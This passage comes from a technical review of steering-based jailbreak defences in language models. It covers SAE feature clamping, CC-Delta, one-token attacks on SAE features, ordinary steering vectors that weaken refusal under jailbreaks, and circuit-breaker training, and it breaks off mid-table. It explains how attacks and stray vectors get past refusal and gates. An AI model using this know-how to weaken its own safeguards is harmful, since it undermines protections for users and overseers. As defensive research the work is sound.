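To clamp a feature f, the operator replaces its value z_f with a constant c before running the decoder. Reconstruction is imperfect, so the operator can also add back the error h − ĥ. Only one feature has changed, and the whole operation reduces to

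h ← h + (c − z_f)d_f,

where d_f is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore steering along d_f with a strength that varies by token. With c = 12, a token on which the feature already has a value of 3 gets a push of 9, and a token on which it is inactive gets the full 12. A high clamp on a refusal feature thus pushes hardest on text that has nothing to do with refusal, which is the opposite of what a gate does.

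### Clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the first detailed test of this idea as a defence. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. In the model's refusal of one harmful request, they found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens. They clamped the activations of these candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and kept the feature that most consistently raised refusals of harmful prompts.

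The table compares clamping at two strengths against a system-prompt instruction to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts, many in the style of jailbreaks. The multi-turn figures are averages over five harmful topics.

| Measure | No control | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% | 70% |
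| Multi-turn attack success rate | 56% | 43% | 33% | 29% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% | 18% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 22% | 36% | 46% | 55% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% | 68% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65% | 60% | 54% | 67% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% | 84% |

Clamping a feature found in one refusal made the model safer across many kinds of harm, in both single messages and conversations, but the side effects were severe. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 blocked another 5% of harmful WildGuard prompts but also another 28% of harmless ones. At the higher clamp, the model lost most of the knowledge measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The system prompt resisted multi-turn attacks slightly better than either clamp with almost no loss of ability, although it made the model refuse more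 harmless XSTest prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it gave wrong answers, and they found no case in which it refused a question. On MMLU, it developed a strong preference for option C. Clamping a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value on every token, rather than from a special conflict between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern at a milder setting, where refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and the mathematics score fell from 79% to 61%.

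Side effects like these are common and partly predictable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activations on ordinary text, then measured how consistent the effect was and how many other features changed. Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours' directions, helped predict both, but the most useful statistic differed between models. Choosing features by these predictions improved both measures on GPT-2 small, but on Llama 3.1 8B it only reduced the effect on other features. A developer could use such predictions to discard some bad candidates with little computation, but would have to rebuild the prediction method for every model.

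### Choosing features by what a jailbreak changes

In 2026 a group from Apple and ETH Zurich argued that the problem lay in how earlier researchers chose their features. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, propose Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, or CC-Delta. It starts from pairs of prompts: a harmful request on its own, and the same request word for word inside a jailbreak. For each pair and each feature, they compute

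shift = (average value on the request's tokens, alone) − (average value on the same tokens, inside the jailbreak).

The words are identical in both averages, so a shift can only come from the surrounding text. Comparing whole prompts would also pick up the jailbreak's own vocabulary and length. They discard features that change in more than 95% of pairs, which probably reflect the format of the templates, and use a statistical test to keep only those that shift consistently in one direction. They then rank the survivors by

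score = |median shift| / standard deviation of the shift.

A feature with a median shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 2. One with a median shift of 5 and a standard deviation of 20 scores only 0.25 because its effect, though larger, is unreliable.

The control adds α times the average shift Δ_f to each of the top-ranked features, usually tens to hundreds of them. By the same algebra as for clamping, this is equivalent to

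h ← h + α Σ Δ_f d_f,

with the sum running over the selected features. Nothing in that sum depends on the prompt, so the operator can compute it once and discard the SAE. The finished control is an ordinary always-on steering vector. The SAE's only role is to decide what goes into the vector and what stays out.

The top 25 features on Llama 3.1 8B all had lower values inside the jailbreaks, and 19 of them were never active there. Jailbreaks may therefore work partly by suppressing features that a plain harmful request would activate, and CC-Delta raises their values again. JBShield, by contrast, is based on the assumption that a jailbreak activates an extra concept. Both accounts could be right, since Assogba and colleagues analyzed only the tokens of the request, while JBShield uses the last token of the whole prompt.

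### How well CC-Delta worked

The test used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and 808 harmful requests, half for choosing features and half for testing. Twelve of the thirteen attacks were published methods that rewrite or wrap a request without using the target model's replies. Assogba and colleagues chose features using five of these twelve and left the other seven out of that step, including all six that reword the request.

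They scored safety as 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score (0 to 100), and also measured general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. For each method, they reported the safest setting that lowered none of these three measures by more than a given number of points. The table shows safety against all twelve attacks when that limit is 10 points. "Ordinary steering" uses a difference-in-means vector between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, and the reminder is a written instruction to behave responsibly.

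| Model | No control | Ordinary steering | CC-Delta | Reminder | Text filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta was safer than ordinary steering on every model, though the gap was negligible on Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary steering did better on the attacks used in feature selection. CC-Delta's advantage was clearer on the seven attacks left out of feature selection, where it achieved the better trade-off on all four models. This is the best evidence that SAE features help a vector to generalise, because the features came only from jailbreaks that contain the request word for word, yet they also worked against attacks that reword it.

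A one-paragraph reminder, which had almost no side effects on the models, beat CC-Delta on Llama and scored 3–7 points below it on the other models. OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to the prompts, beat CC-Delta by 8–19 points. This comparison somewhat favours the filter because it does not count harmless prompts that the filter would block. CC-Delta can reach a safety score of about 99 on every model, but fluency collapses at the strength required.

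The thirteenth attack, PAIR, uses another language model to revise each prompt in light of the target's replies. Assogba and colleagues call it adaptive, but it is a general-purpose black-box attack that nobody designed against CC-Delta. It was much more effective than the other twelve:

| Model | No control | Ordinary steering (10-point limit) | CC-Delta (10-point limit) | Ordinary steering (25-point limit) | CC-Delta (25-point limit) | Text filter on prompts |
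|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 39.4 |

When only a small loss of ability was allowed, no method protected the models well, and the text filter again did better than CC-Delta. CC-Delta beat the filter on three of the four models only when it was allowed to lower one of the ability measures by up to 25 points. Instruction following usually declined first. That is a large loss for a general assistant, but a developer might accept it for the small share of prompts that a gate flags.

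CC-Delta also lets users adjust both the number of features and the strength, whereas ordinary steering has only the strength. The extra combinations give it more chances to land just inside a limit, which may exaggerate its lead a little. But they can't explain the whole lead, because the gain needs both the SAE and the selection procedure. When Assogba and colleagues removed the token matching and the statistical filtering on Llama, steering with SAE features ruined the model's ability. Applying the token matching to ordinary steering didn't help either, since safety then stopped improving as the strength rose.

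### Why AxBench found the opposite

A year earlier, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a large benchmark to compare prompting, fine-tuning, SAEs and several kinds of trained vector. Even simple baselines outperformed the SAEs. This result and the losses on Phi-3 Mini persuaded many researchers that SAEs were a poor tool for steering.

Assogba and colleagues reply that such tests steered only a handful of features and relied too much on automatically written labels to pick them. Independent work supports the point about labels. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread described ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt, so someone choosing by description alone could easily pick one that had no effect there.

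A person would not have picked the features that CC-Delta chose on Llama. The top-ranked one activates on text about legal limits to free speech, the next has no discernible pattern, and the third seems to respond to stories about musicians, many of which mention danger or harm. Steering with SAEs worked better once the researchers ignored what the features appeared to mean. This undercuts one of the original arguments for SAEs, that developers would understand what they were changing.

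The two papers also tested different things. AxBench compared general tools for steering toward concepts, whereas CC-Delta used 2,020 matched pairs of prompts to tune a vector for one purpose. An SAE can work poorly as a source of ready-made controls and still be good at removing noise from a steering vector. CC-Delta also mainly outperformed other steering methods. Its results against a written reminder and a text filter fit AxBench's warning about simple baselines fairly well.

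### Small changes in wording alter the features

SAE features could also serve as a gate that allows steering only when a feature for harm is active. That requires the features to stay stable when the wording changes. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this stability in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of model, SAE and dataset. They had white-box access and could change or add only one token.

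Their four scenarios combine two goals with two levels of detail. The goal was either to change the features in any way or to make them resemble those of a particular unrelated text. The target was either the whole set of active features or a single chosen one. On Gemma 2 9B with harmful prompts, the results were:

| Target | Any change | Toward an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set of active features | Only about 20–30% of the original features remained active | Overlap with the unrelated text nearly doubled |
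| One chosen feature | Active features were easy to switch off, but the least active ones never switched on | The testers could switch most chosen features on or off |

Across the single-feature tests, the testers could manipulate more than 60% of the chosen features, and about 90% when they tried to switch one off. The features that never switched on were probably "dead" ones, which no input activates. Even replacing one word with a synonym left only 66–73% of the active features in place on average, although it never switched any of the individually chosen features on or off. A gate based on one well-chosen feature might therefore withstand casual rewording, but not a deliberate attack.

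The models' own activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the activations, and the attacks raised its miss rate by at most 2.3 percentage points. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the SAE. But the attacks targeted the SAE features, so this doesn't show that a classifier would withstand attacks aimed at it. Derya and Sunar got past JBShield's gate, which reads directions straight from the activations.

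CC-Delta largely avoids this weakness because it adds the same vector regardless of which features are active. Clamping also avoids it because it sets the feature to a chosen value regardless of its previous value. The weakness matters for gates and for any monitoring that reads the features.

### Knowing about a hazard without acting on it

Reading a concept reliably does not guarantee control over it either. In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested four ways of correcting a model through its internal concepts on 400 medical cases, some written by a physician and some from real patient messages. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, meaning the patient needed urgent attention, and the other 256 benign.

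In its answers, Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the 144 hazards, a 45% detection rate. Yet a linear classifier applied to its activations reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would score a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. The two figures are different kinds of measure, but the gap is clearly large.

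The researchers then tried to turn this internal knowledge into correct answers. One arm of the study used Steerling-8B, which is built to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that an operator can reset. The other arms used Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
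| Resetting random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Clamping 20 SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Moving activations at one layer toward those of detected hazards (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering vector at high strength (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Resetting the hazard concepts did no better than resetting random ones, so the apparent corrections probably just resulted from disturbing the model. The only intervention with a clear net benefit was the steering vector, which pointed from the average activation on missed hazards to the average on detected ones. It raised the number of hazards detected from 65 to 80 of 144, but more than three quarters of the original misses remained.

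The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. The SAE for Phi-3 Mini allowed only 32 of its 24,576 features to be active per token. Clamping features in Basu and colleagues' SAE changed no answers, even at double strength or with random features, which suggests that the intervention was too weak to affect the model. They write that no ready-made SAE existed for Qwen 2.5 7B, but Assogba and colleagues used a public one for the same model. Repeating the experiment with that SAE would be a fairer test.

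The wider warning is better supported, and it fits Zou and colleagues' early observation that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly. The steering vector and the direction that best separated hazardous from benign cases had a cosine similarity of only 0.50.

### Steering with single neurons

SAEs became popular partly because researchers believed that a model's own neurons were too tangled to interpret, but recent work disputes this. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the classic evidence for tangled neurons had ordinary explanations, such as design flaws in an early image model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, sampled what neurons add to a language model's residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled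 cases.

Each active neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current value a:

h ← h + a·w.

The neuron is therefore a small steering vector whose strength depends on the context, and an operator can add w directly without training anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), these vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

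Neurons can match trained methods at steering, but this does not show that they withstand jailbreaks, and a vector taken from a neuron could have the same side effects as one from an SAE. Still, finding a suitable neuron takes no labelled examples and no second network, so an SAE is worth training only if it produces a better vector. CC-Delta produced a better vector than a difference in means did, and the obvious next step is to compare it with neurons on the same unfamiliar attacks.

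## Can steering for a harmless purpose weaken safety?

Developers also steer models for purposes unrelated to jailbreaks, such as answering in a fixed format or refusing fewer harmless requests. The steering vectors change the same activations that determine whether the model refuses, so they may weaken refusal by accident. An attacker who can only send prompts would then find the model easier to jailbreak.

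### Three kinds of specificity

A steering vector is specific if it changes the target behaviour and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this requirement into three parts. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as mathematics. Control specificity means that it keeps related behaviours the developer wants to preserve. If the aim is to reduce over-refusal, for example, the model should still refuse harmful requests. Robust specificity means that these related behaviours also survive unfamiliar conditions, such as jailbreaks. For each part they compute

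Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model),

where m is a score on which higher is better.

They also reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included some measure of general specificity and two at least partly measured control specificity, but none measured robust specificity.

### Fewer refusals, more successful jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé used five methods and 256 training examples to build vectors that reduce over-refusal. Two of the methods were the difference in means and a linear probe, which uses the weights of a classifier trained to separate two sets of activations. Two others trained the vector on the desired answers. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, starts from a direction for false refusals and subtracts part of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals. The other four also had some protection against weakening justified refusals, because their training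 examples included harmful requests paired with refusals.

The jailbreak test combined 25 published jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 prompts. A guard model rated how harmful each answer was, and the safety score is one minus that rating. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Over-refused harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
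|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84, up 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.97, −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55, −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84, up 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.88, −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60, −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68, up 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.95, −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92, −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63, up 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.92, +0.04 | 0.60, −0.16 to −0.10 |

Every method lowered safety under jailbreaks on every model, but safety on plain harmful requests changed little in most cases. The models also mostly kept their general ability. A developer who checked only benchmarks and plain harmful requests would have approved most of these vectors. Leaving the harmful examples out of the training data made little difference to either result.

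The largest loss came from the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Safety fell from 0.97 to 0.87 on plain harmful requests and from 0.55 to 0.25 under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé call the second change a 55% drop because they divide the loss by the starting score:

(0.55 − 0.25) / 0.55 ≈ 55%.

In absolute terms, it is a drop of 30 percentage points. The same calculation gives a drop of about 10% for plain requests.

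The two losses are closer in size when measured as odds. If the scores are treated as probabilities, the odds of a safe answer to a plain request fell from about 32 to 1 to about 7 to 1, roughly a fifth of their original value. Under jailbreaks they fell from 1.2 to 1 to 0.33 to 1, slightly more than a quarter of their original value. The same push toward compliance could therefore have caused both losses. Most plain requests would still be refused after that push because they start far from the point at which the model stops refusing. Jailbreaks start close to that point, so more of them would get through.

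Goyal and Daumé propose a different explanation, based on overlapping activations. They plotted Qwen's activations along the two directions of greatest variation and found that jailbroken requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking prompts would then do the same for disguised harmful ones. The Gemma results fit this explanation better, because steering made responses to plain harmful requests slightly safer and responses to jailbreaks more dangerous, which a uniform push would not do. But a plot of two directions omits most of the activation, and the harmfulness direction that Zou and colleagues found in Vicuna still worked under jailbreaks, so the overlap may be only partial.

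The problem also affects behavior other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely more on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. After steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered about as accurately as before when the prompt contained no extra information, but its accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.21–0.25 when the prompt contained irrelevant information.

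### Compliance and output format

Some loss of safety is unsurprising when steering makes a model refuse less. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested steering for a purpose less related to refusal, making models answer in JSON, a structured data format. They built the steering vector from the average difference between requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. For comparison, they built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply.

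Both vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B, from 9% to 6% on Llama-2-7B and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3-8B. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6–13 percentage points.

Compliance steering and JSON steering also raised the attack success rate (ASR) on 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, on all three models. Compliance steering raised it from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, while preventing only two refusals per hundred harmless requests. JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B, although nothing in the vector's training data concerned safety.

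Xiong and colleagues then ran automated black-box attacks that revised each request based on the steered model's replies. The attackers could not see or change the steering. The table shows the ASR on Llama-2-7B.

| Attack | Requests | No steering | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 89% | 95% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |

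The CoP result is solid, but in the tests with 50 requests, JSON steering added only two or three successes. Successes increased in all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. These models are also old, and CoP already broke Llama-2-7B most of the time without steering.

The measured size of the effect depends on the judge. On a different set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25% according to one judge and 86% according to another. Compliance steering lowered these rates to 11% and 30%, a large loss of safety by either measure.

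Why would a format instruction affect refusal? Xiong and colleagues point to the start of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, so

P(answer | prompt) = P(first k tokens | prompt) × P(rest | prompt, first k tokens).

A response that begins with an apology usually becomes a refusal, but if the first few tokens open a JSON object, the model has started to answer and tends to continue. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, which fits this explanation.

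They also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. Suppose that the model refuses when the score w · h is high enough, where h is the activation and w is a direction that detects harm. Adding αv changes the score to

w · h + α(w · v),

so any vector with a negative w · v moves harmful requests toward the harmless side. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of harmful requests crossed the dividing line under either kind of steering. Such maps distort distances, and Xiong and colleagues themselves treat this one as illustrative.

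Changing the examples used to build a compliance vector can make it safer. Xiong and colleagues built one from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests was 4% without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. Under the CoP attack, the rates were 73%, 93% and 76%, in the same order. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests, but only from 2% to 1%, so it may be safer partly because its effect is weaker. Goyal and Daumé had also added harmful examples with refusals, but found no such protection against jailbreaks in tests on four models.

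### Which vectors change safety

If even a format vector can weaken refusal, developers need a way to tell which vectors are dangerous. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li and colleagues looked for one by testing vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and a desire to survive. They used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave it 100 harmful requests, both on their own and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

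Steering changed the attack success rate (ASR) by between −50 and +57 percentage points, depending on the behaviour and model. The changes were typically below 15 points on plain requests and much larger under the jailbreaks. Flipping the sign of a steering vector roughly reversed its effect, so the same vector could make a model safer or less safe.

The effect of steering toward a behaviour was hard to predict from the behaviour's name. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised the ASR, as one might expect. But steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it, and so did steering toward coordination with other AIs, even though that behaviour sounds risky.

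The vector's angle to the refusal direction was a much better guide. Li and colleagues computed that direction as Arditi and colleagues had done and measured its cosine similarity with each steering vector. They summarised each vector's effect on safety as

slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3.

A vector that raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 10% to 70% over three units of steering strength has a slope of 20 points per unit. Under one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its slope was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. Steering lowered the ASR when the vector pointed toward refusal and raised it when the vector pointed away.

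The exception was the smallest model, Qwen 3B, with a correlation of 0.15. Steering changed its ASR by an average of only 1.4 points under that jailbreak, so there was almost no effect to predict. Its correlations were −0.82 with plain requests and −0.94 with the other jailbreak, so the relationship seems to hold for this model too, at least where steering has a noticeable effect. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but the results are otherwise consistent across models and conditions.

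Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Under both jailbreaks, a given difference in cosine similarity went with a larger difference in slope on the bigger Qwen models, but there was no clear trend on plain requests. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so longer vectors in the larger models could explain part of the pattern.

Vectors that increase safety can also make models refuse more harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights sharply increased these refusals, while a vector for self-awareness, which raised the ASR, reduced them. Both effects are what one would expect from accidentally steering with a refusal vector.

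Steering can also unintentionally change behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025), which compared five methods on three models, reports that steering to reduce hallucination shifted the models' political views unpredictably.

### Removing the refusal-aligned part

A correlation does not show that the overlap causes the change in safety. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lies along the refusal direction:

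v′ = v − (v · r)r,

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. For example, let v = (1, −2) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · r = −1, so v pushes the model away from refusal. Subtracting −1 × r gives v′ = (1.6, −1.2), which is perpendicular to r and has 89% of the original length. The model's own activations keep their refusal component, because the edit changes only the vector.

Removing the overlap reduced the average size of the ASR changes by only 11–25%, depending on the model. On Qwen 14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap is therefore only part of the cause, because steering with v′ would otherwise have left the ASR almost unchanged.

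Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so v′ can still overlap with the others. Later layers may also turn a perpendicular push into one along the refusal direction. In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a refusal "subspace", meaning a set of directions, which fits the first reason. Partial orthogonalization was similarly limited in Goyal and Daumé's test. It removes some of the overlap with justified refusals, but safety under jailbreaks still fell from 0.55 to 0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B.

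Removing the overlap with refusal may also weaken the behaviour that the developer wanted. Li and colleagues did not measure this, so we don't know how much that behaviour weakened in exchange for even their modest improvement. The loss probably depends on the vector's purpose. A JSON vector might lose little, but a compliance vector is essentially a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so removing the overlap would remove most of its effect. The edit also removes the accidental safety gains of vectors that point toward refusal.

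The same edit works much better against deliberate tampering. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that it recovered about 82% of the safety lost to poisoned vectors that people might share online.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to learn which direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. The method searches for a direction u whose removal from the vector minimises

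L_safety(u), subject to L_effect(u) ≤ ε and L_refusal(u) ≤ 0.

Here L_safety measures the loss of safety, L_effect measures the change in the intended behaviour, and L_refusal measures the increase in refusals of harmless prompts compared with the unsteered model. During the search, the method puts less weight on a limit that the current solution already meets, which leaves more room to improve safety. The developer has to choose ε, and a smaller value preserves more of the steering but restores less safety.

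According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, removing a single learned direction from steering vectors substantially reduced the damage to safety across several models and behaviours, with little loss of the steering effect. It also reduced the damage under types of attack that were not used to find the direction. This suggests that the part of a steering vector that weakens safety can lie mostly along one direction, even when that direction is not the standard refusal direction.

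### Random and unrelated directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions, with no purpose at all. The models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench without steering, but complied 1–13% of the time with random steering, depending on the model and the prompt. In the main test of 1,000 random directions, compliance averaged 4.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

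The loss of safety did not come from a general breakdown of the model. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, and at the strength used in the main test, Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge benchmark fell by less than 1%. People who checked 100 answers the judge had marked as harmful agreed with 94 of them. Vulnerability varied with the kind of request, from 13% for fraud to 0.1% for sexual content.

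The researchers repeated the test on Llama with 1,000 SAE features, many of which represent harmless concepts. The average was again 4.6%, and 817 features produced a harmful answer to at least one request. That number sounds alarming, but it adds little to the average. If every feature had a 4.6% chance on each of 100 requests, the share that succeeded at least once would be

1 − 0.954^100 ≈ 99%.

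Steering with the most harmful feature, which represents verbs such as "might" and "could", broke refusal on 35 of the 100 requests. Another of the most harmful features represents brand identity, which a company could plausibly want to steer. Using that feature on a public service for steering Llama led to harmful answers at the default settings. Korznikov and colleagues chose this feature because it had already proved harmful, so the example shows only that such failures can happen in ordinary use.

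A feature that broke refusal for one category of harm was often barely more likely than average to break it for another. A developer therefore cannot show that a steering vector is safe by testing it on a few harmful requests.

### How much does overlap with refusal explain?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that overlap with the refusal direction cannot explain their results. The 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with that direction. The feature that jailbroke the model on 35 requests had a similarity of 0.005.

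They measured SAE features rather than random vectors, but geometry leads to the same conclusion for the latter. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so

1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

Very few random vectors point strongly toward or away from refusal. The weak link between categories of harm is also hard to explain if every vector acts through the same direction.

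Still, the argument has weaknesses. A small cosine similarity can matter if the vector is long, and these vectors were long compared with the activations. The unsteered models also started at an attack success rate of 0%, so steering could only raise it, and the average would go up even if half of the vectors strengthened refusal and half weakened it.

The third consideration is a result from Korznikov and colleagues, who averaged several random directions that had each weakened refusal on the same request. The average weakened refusal on other requests about four times as often as a single random direction did, though it was less effective on one of the models. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each direction and keeps what they share, so the harmful directions probably had something in common. Korznikov and colleagues do not report whether this common part lies along the refusal direction.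 Measuring that would directly test the explanation.

For vectors that represent traits such as sycophancy, overlap with refusal is the best available predictor of how steering affects safety, and it explains the direction of the largest changes. It is only a partial explanation, since most of the effect remained after the overlap was removed. It also does not explain why steering with a feature almost perpendicular to refusal broke the model's safety on a third of the requests. A low cosine similarity with refusal is therefore not enough to call a vector safe. Xiong and colleagues recommend running safety tests, including automated attacks, on the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

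## Do circuit breakers hold up?

A steering vector leaves a model's harmful abilities intact, so a prompt that avoids or outweighs the vector's effect can still bring them out. Circuit breakers are designed to block the abilities themselves, through fine-tuning that makes harmful answers break down. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard method, representation rerouting.

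People can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, but harmful answers vary less. If a model represents a harmful answer in the same way whichever prompt led to it, redirecting that representation should also stop jailbreaks that nobody has seen yet. Much of the later evidence concerns whether that assumption holds.

### How representation rerouting works

Training uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model without safety restrictions. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and the harmless questions from XSTest. For Llama-3-8B, they also added examples of refusals.

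A model that already refuses well poses a problem for circuit breaker training, because it refuses harmful requests and so never forms the representations behind a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers in the training data without the requests that led to them, so that the model processes the harmful text without the cue that would normally make it refuse.

Let h be the original model's representation of a text, meaning its activations at chosen layers, and let h′ be the representation of the same text in the copy under training. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

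L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. If h is (3, 4), the loss is 1 when h′ is still (3, 4), 0.6 when h′ is (5, 0), and 0 when h′ is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to h. It is also 0 when h′ is (−3, −4), so training gains nothing by pushing the representation past perpendicular.

On retained text, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖.

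Training minimises a weighted sum of the two,

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T,

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α sets the overall weight. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10. The weights were therefore 10 on rerouting and 0 on retention at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the end. This order makes sense because the copy starts out identical to the original, so at first there is no damage to repair.

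Zou and colleagues trained small add-on weights and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU. They also tried pushing harmful representations toward a fixed random direction, but that version failed to train properly.

The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of a harmful answer. Later layers receive a representation unlike the one that normally leads to such an answer, and the text tends to become incoherent. The model also has no explicit gate for rerouting, so whether it happens on a new prompt depends on how closely the prompt's representation resembles those in the circuit breaker set.

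### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used an automated judge and checked its verdicts by hand. The attacks were general-purpose, and some used white-box access. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
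|---|---|---|---|---|
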